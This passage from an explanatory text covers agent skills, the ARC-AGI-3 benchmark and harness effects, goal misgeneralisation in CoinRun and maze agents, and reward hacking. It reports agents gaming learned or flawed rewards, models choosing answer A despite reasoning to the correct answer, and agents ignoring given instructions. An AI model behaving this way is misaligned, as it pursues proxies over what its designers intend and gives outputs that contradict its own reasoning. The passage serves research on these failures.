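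The SkillsBench results fit this explanation. Instructions of compact or standard length raised pass rates by 19 to 21.5 points, but exhaustive documentation raised them by less than one point. The most useful skills contained what an agent could not have guessed: the accepted data source, a quirk in a file format, or a tested script with sensible defaults. Scripts are ordinary code, so some of the competence these skills provide is still explicitly programmed.

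Written skills share some weaknesses of expert systems. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had skills. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better approach that the model would have used unaided, or directed it to a tool that it could not debug. These skills described one correct method without stating when it applies, as the rules in expert systems often did. Agents can also disregard a skill, and some acknowledged the instructions but did not use them. A company that needs its agent never to delete a customer's records should therefore block the command in the harness.

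### Games without instructions

All these agents start with a known goal. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine intelligence, released 135 games in which players have to work out the goal for themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what these actions do or how to win. The designers excluded words, digits and familiar symbols, including conventions such as green for "go". The model's prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

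The player knows neither how the world responds (*P* in the notation of the opening section) nor the reward (*r*). Completing a level is the only clear sign of progress. The first level is easy and teaches the basic mechanism, and later levels combine several mechanisms. A player who presses keys at random should complete a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a fairly good first-time human player completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level scores

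*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent and then has to stop. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so an agent that completed only the first level of every such game, at human speed, would score 6.7 per cent. The early scores of under 1 per cent therefore mean that models rarely completed even the easy levels efficiently.

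The foundation says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. A typical person would not necessarily score 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

For the official results the foundation uses 55 harder games that it does not publish. The scores rose quickly:

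| Model | Score on unpublished games | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | Official |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Official |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | Official |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

The March figure comes from the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37 per cent under an earlier scoring rule. In late October EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two figures for Astra, the second of which leaves almost no room for improvement.

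### What the harness contributes

The two Astra scores come from the same model run in different harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning behind each move and condenses the history when it gets too long. Neither harness contains advice about the games.

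OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 40 frames, while some games run to several hundred. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but the 38.3 is for the public games, which are easier.

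AdA, an older agent that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, shows why memory matters. It learned by reinforcement learning across a huge number of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The rules for how objects combined were often hidden, and the agent got several tries at each task. Experimenting on the first try could therefore help on the next, and AdA learned to experiment. It adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. Its parameters did not change during a task, so it had to keep everything it discovered in its memory of earlier steps. A language model in a game is in the same position, so it loses anything it has learned that the harness deletes from its memory.

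With its memory intact, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent across six reasoning-effort settings. In the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent. The two highest scores came from different effort settings, but at the maximum setting the gap was still 36 points. The adapter supplied no strategy, so the model could evidently work out the games itself, but it could use this ability fully only when the harness let it build on its earlier conclusions. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning kept, so deleting it is itself a distribution shift.

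ARC Prize still has reason to report the Standard score, because every company's model gets the same interface and the foundation believes that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. Neither harness matches the human test exactly, though the adapter is closer in one respect, because human players also kept their thoughts between moves. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

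A harness built for the benchmark can contain competence of its own. Researchers hired by the foundation built harnesses when they knew only three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over from games their builders have seen to new ones. But neither game was among the three, so the hand-written strategy transferred to one new game and failed on another. High scores on the public games mean even less, because the foundation has released a program that gets 100 per cent by replaying human moves. A custom system is also listed at 100 per cent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

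### Rules that the agent writes for itself

In the Standard harness, Astra recorded each game in its own shorthand, with coordinates, lengths of moving parts and planned sequences of moves. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote programs. For a maze game with guards, it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Other researchers build agents around this method. In *Schema* (2026), for example, an agent writes programs that model an unknown game.

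An engineer supplied the equations that Look's textbook planners used to search for a path. Here, unlike in the earlier cases, the learned model supplies the equations and ordinary code does the search. The result is an explicit specification that people can read and test, although no person wrote it. This approach works partly because the games have fixed rules and exact states. A patrol that moves one cell per turn is much easier to describe in a program than an oncoming driver who may or may not slow down.

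Researchers disagree about what limited the earlier models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes their failures to perception rather than planning, since the models receive the picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation had argued that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game through the same interface once it had the right strategy. That result shows only that perception was good enough in that one game.

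It is also unclear how new the games were to the later models. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) warns that an agent that improves on a familiar kind of task may be recalling its pretraining instead of learning a new rule. The foundation designed its games to avoid this and deliberately made the unpublished ones different from the public ones. But it suspects that companies' models had trained, on purpose or not, on material like its previous two benchmarks. A Google model once used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. Developers could similarly generate many lookalike games to train on, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent came from such training. Even so, Astra with the adapter and maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not relying on slow trial and error.

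Training across many games can also produce an agent that follows instructions. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, builds on the company's Gemini language model and plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can carry out a person's instructions in games it did not train on. In a new game, SIMA 2 is told the goal, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 also has to infer it.

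ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the ARC Prize games have deterministic rules and definite goals. A player who has guessed the wrong goal can tell, because the level does not end. Many tasks outside games give no such signal, so an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong goal without anything to stop it.

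## Agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the game to show that an agent can keep its skill in a new situation but use it to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

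### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 100,000 computer-generated game levels. The agent saw the pixels on the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for touching a coin, which also ended the level. The layout varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

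The agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so seeing it had some effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different training algorithm, but their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

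When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. Randomising its position in more levels reduced the failure further.

The researchers also examined what the original agent had learned instead. Besides the policy, the agent has a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right through it and beyond in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to go right, although the reward was only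 ever for the coin.

### Mazes, keys and chests

The same researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when they later moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped only a little. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

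In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use location as a clue. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line, and the agent had no way to learn which feature mattered.

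The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

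### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. Suppose they had instead rewarded it for reaching the end of the level:

| Situation | Reward for the coin | Reward for the end of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent reaches the coin at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training: an enemy kills the agent on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Test: the agent takes a coin halfway along | 10 | 0 |
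| Test: the agent jumps over the coin and runs to the end | 0 | 10 |

The two rewards, *r* and *r′*, give every run in training the same score, so every policy π has the same expected return *J*(π) under both. Training on *r′* would have adjusted the network in the same way, so nothing in the training process could favour the coin.

What the agent learns then depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour goals that use simpler features or that the agent can achieve more often along the way. This would explain why the agent pursued keys, since it picks up a key before it can open a chest. But these biases are hard to predict in detail. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then had them choose between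 pairs of objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem. The two studies used different objects and colours, so their results don't contradict each other, but a designer could not have predicted either result from the other.

The problem can arise even if the two goals' rewards sometimes differ in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is best for the unintended goal can do badly on the intended one. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within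 ε of the best possible return, it may settle on the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.02, for example, ignoring the coin lowers the average return in training by at most 0.02, but could lower it by nearly 1 in a world where the coin is always somewhere else. The proof makes no assumptions about the learner's biases, so it shows only that the failure is possible.

When training fits more than one goal, the ambiguity can also work in the designers' favour. Gigaflow's self-play driving policy trained on shorter red lights, where "wait until the light is green" fitted well enough. It still waits when a red light lasts much longer than any in its training, although its reward could favour running it.

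### Lost skill, wrong goal or wrong reward

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without assuming reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already achieves that goal well without such help. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal that also fitted the training.

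In one example, an agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses it for each wrong one. During training, a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though it received its past rewards as an input and so had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

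When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of skill did less damage than following the wrong partner, because a stuck agent collects few penalties.

Another of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When given sums with one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked the right questions. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the correct answer. Every sample dialogue had included at least one question.

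A wrongly written reward can produce equally competent behaviour, but the agent's score shows the difference:

| Failure | Behaviour in the new situation | Score on the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Incompetent | Low |
| Wrong goal | Competent | Low |
| Wrongly written reward | Competent | High |

The Tartu driving policy that avoided the red-light penalty by going around the line belongs in the last row. So does an agent described in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, it had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Its reward came from a learned model that also gave points for being close to success, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The agent that hoarded keys behaved similarly, but its reward was only for chests, and the fault was in what it learned from that reward.

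The two faults need different repairs. Rewriting the reward would not have helped in CoinRun, where it was already correct. If the reward is wrong, more training doesn't help and can make matters worse. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid games with flawed rewards, and kept a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward and the hidden score in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A system can also have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

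### A language model that always picks A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin problem for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the same score by solving the problems or by always choosing A. The test had 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

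| Model | Accuracy after training with shuffled answers | Accuracy after training with A always correct | How often the second version chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 67% | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 82% | 31% | 94% |

Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the Llama model is slightly bigger than one of the Qwen models that did so.

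The language models wrote out their reasoning, which gives more direct evidence of intact skill than a game can. In some cases the model worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. A program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one found this in 29 per cent of answers from the small Qwen model and 19 per cent from one with 3 billion parameters. A second language model, acting as judge, found it in 43 and 66 per cent. The judge probably overcounts, since it also reported the problem in 11 per cent of answers from the small model trained with shuffled options, where the program found almost none. Even the lower figures show that these models had not simply forgotten how to do the mathematics.

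The early training stages may have encouraged the split, because the models first practised giving only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning. But the models trained with shuffled answers went through the same stages and rarely contradicted their own reasoning, so those stages cannot be the whole cause.

The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the small Qwen model's rate of choosing A rose from 27 to 77 per cent. In another test, the model chose between a harmful course of action and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when that option was A, but never when it was B. Someone who saw only the first arrangement might have concluded that the model had acquired a harmful goal, when it was only responding to the option's position.

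### Goal or habit

Critics can object that choosing A or running right is only a habit, and that researchers who call it a "goal" are inventing a purpose to fit a pattern. The cloned driving policies that repeated their previous action also had a habit, but few people would say that staying at a red light was their goal.

Shah and colleagues reply that their definition requires no inner representation of a goal and no desire, only behaviour that would count as doing some task well. This answers the objection that they are attributing a mind to the machine, but it makes the word "goal" less useful for predicting behaviour. An agent that internally represents a destination as its goal will look for another route if its usual one is blocked, whereas an agent with a fixed habit will walk into the obstacle.

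Langosco and colleagues also propose a test of whether a run is more probable if the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward or a "device" that responds to what is in front of it by fixed rules. In a grid world, runs to the target's former location had a probability of over 99.9 per cent of coming from an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for runs in which the system wandered at random until it came across a memorised path. However, the researchers had constructed these runs to represent each kind of failure. The test can evidently separate clear cases, but it needs too much computation for large environments, and they did not apply it to CoinRun.

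The evidence that these agents pursue goals is stronger in some experiments than in others. The mouse had to find a new route to the corner in every maze, and the partner-following agent had to follow whatever path the partner took, so a fixed sequence of moves would have failed. The CoinRun agent needed skill to get past enemies, but its habit of running straight through the end wall fits "keep going right" better than "reach the end". Brown and Young found that their agents' preferences were largely consistent. They scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and for 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. But a simple attraction to certain shapes and colours could produce the same consistency.

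Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle whether an agent has a goal, partly because an agent may fail from lack of skill rather than lack of a goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, to find its way to a target on a grid, and trained small networks to read information from its internal activity. The networks recovered a rough map of the grid, including the target, and several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information, which is better evidence of a goal than a successful route would be. But the researchers stated the goal in the prompt, so the result does not show that the CoinRun agent had anything similar.

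### More varied training

The proposed remedy with the best experimental support is adding training situations in which the goals lead to different actions. Besides the 2 per cent result, Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent could find the coin anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the last fifth of it. In another game, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, because it had rarely been in a world without monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had more experience without monsters, and it went back to collecting apples once they were gone.

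The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training failed until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing in two games, and about 1 per cent in a third. They then tried a method that looks for these levels automatically by measuring regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and nearly 1 when it is elsewhere. The method keeps the levels with the highest regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly, so rare levels with the cheese elsewhere soon become common in training.

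In theory, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most ε in any mix of levels, which rules out the failure described above. The method worked in the cheese-in-the-corner game when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it used a program that knew the best possible return for every level. With a realistic estimate of that return, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the right levels and a reward that is correct in them.

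Varying the training data seems to work better from the start than as a later correction. Some models recovered after Mishra and colleagues trained them for 200 more steps with shuffled answers, but two of the three copies of the small Qwen model still chose A for about 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions. Brown and Young likewise found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target.

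### Asking when several goals fit

A system could also keep every goal that fits its training and ask a person when they disagree. Shah and colleagues give an example of an assistant that books flights and learns what its user, Alice, wants from her past choices. It scores each flight by adding up weights for cost, stops and night travel. Two of the many sets of weights that fit her choices are (−1, −5, −3), which are her real preferences, and (1, −5, 2), under which she likes expensive night flights. The first two rows below come from a past choice, and the last two are a new choice added for illustration:

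| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |
| New: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |

Both sets of weights explain why Alice picked the first flight, but they rank the new flights differently. An assistant that had kept only the wrong weights would book the expensive night flight, while one that had kept both could ask her which flight she prefers.

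Shah and colleagues proposed this approach but did not test it. They warn that a system which acts only when all the possible goals agree may be too cautious to be useful. A large neural network also has no short list of weights to compare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and can accept a penalty to consult an expert. This could help when designers cannot create levels in advance that distinguish the possible goals, but the agent would have to recognise that a moved coin is a reason to ask.

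### Stating the goal

Designers can also give the policy its goal as an input, as Gigaflow does with reward weights and π0.7 with sentences. The input helps only if it varies during training. If every CoinRun level had come with the instruction "collect the coin", the agent could have ignored it and earned the same reward by running right. The language models that Chu and colleagues trained on compass directions similarly ignored the list of permitted actions. Gopher's prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew the value of every variable, but it still asked for the value of 6. π0.7 is a more encouraging case, since it trained on many different instructions and could follow ones that contradicted its recordings.

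A model given an explicit goal can still be drawn to other things. Arghal and colleagues put a key that opened nothing on the grid, and GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In a second test, two equally short routes led to the target and one passed the key, and the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The key did little harm to the model's success. The model still reached the target in 99 per cent of runs in the first test. In the second, it succeeded in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without it, but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could be due to chance.
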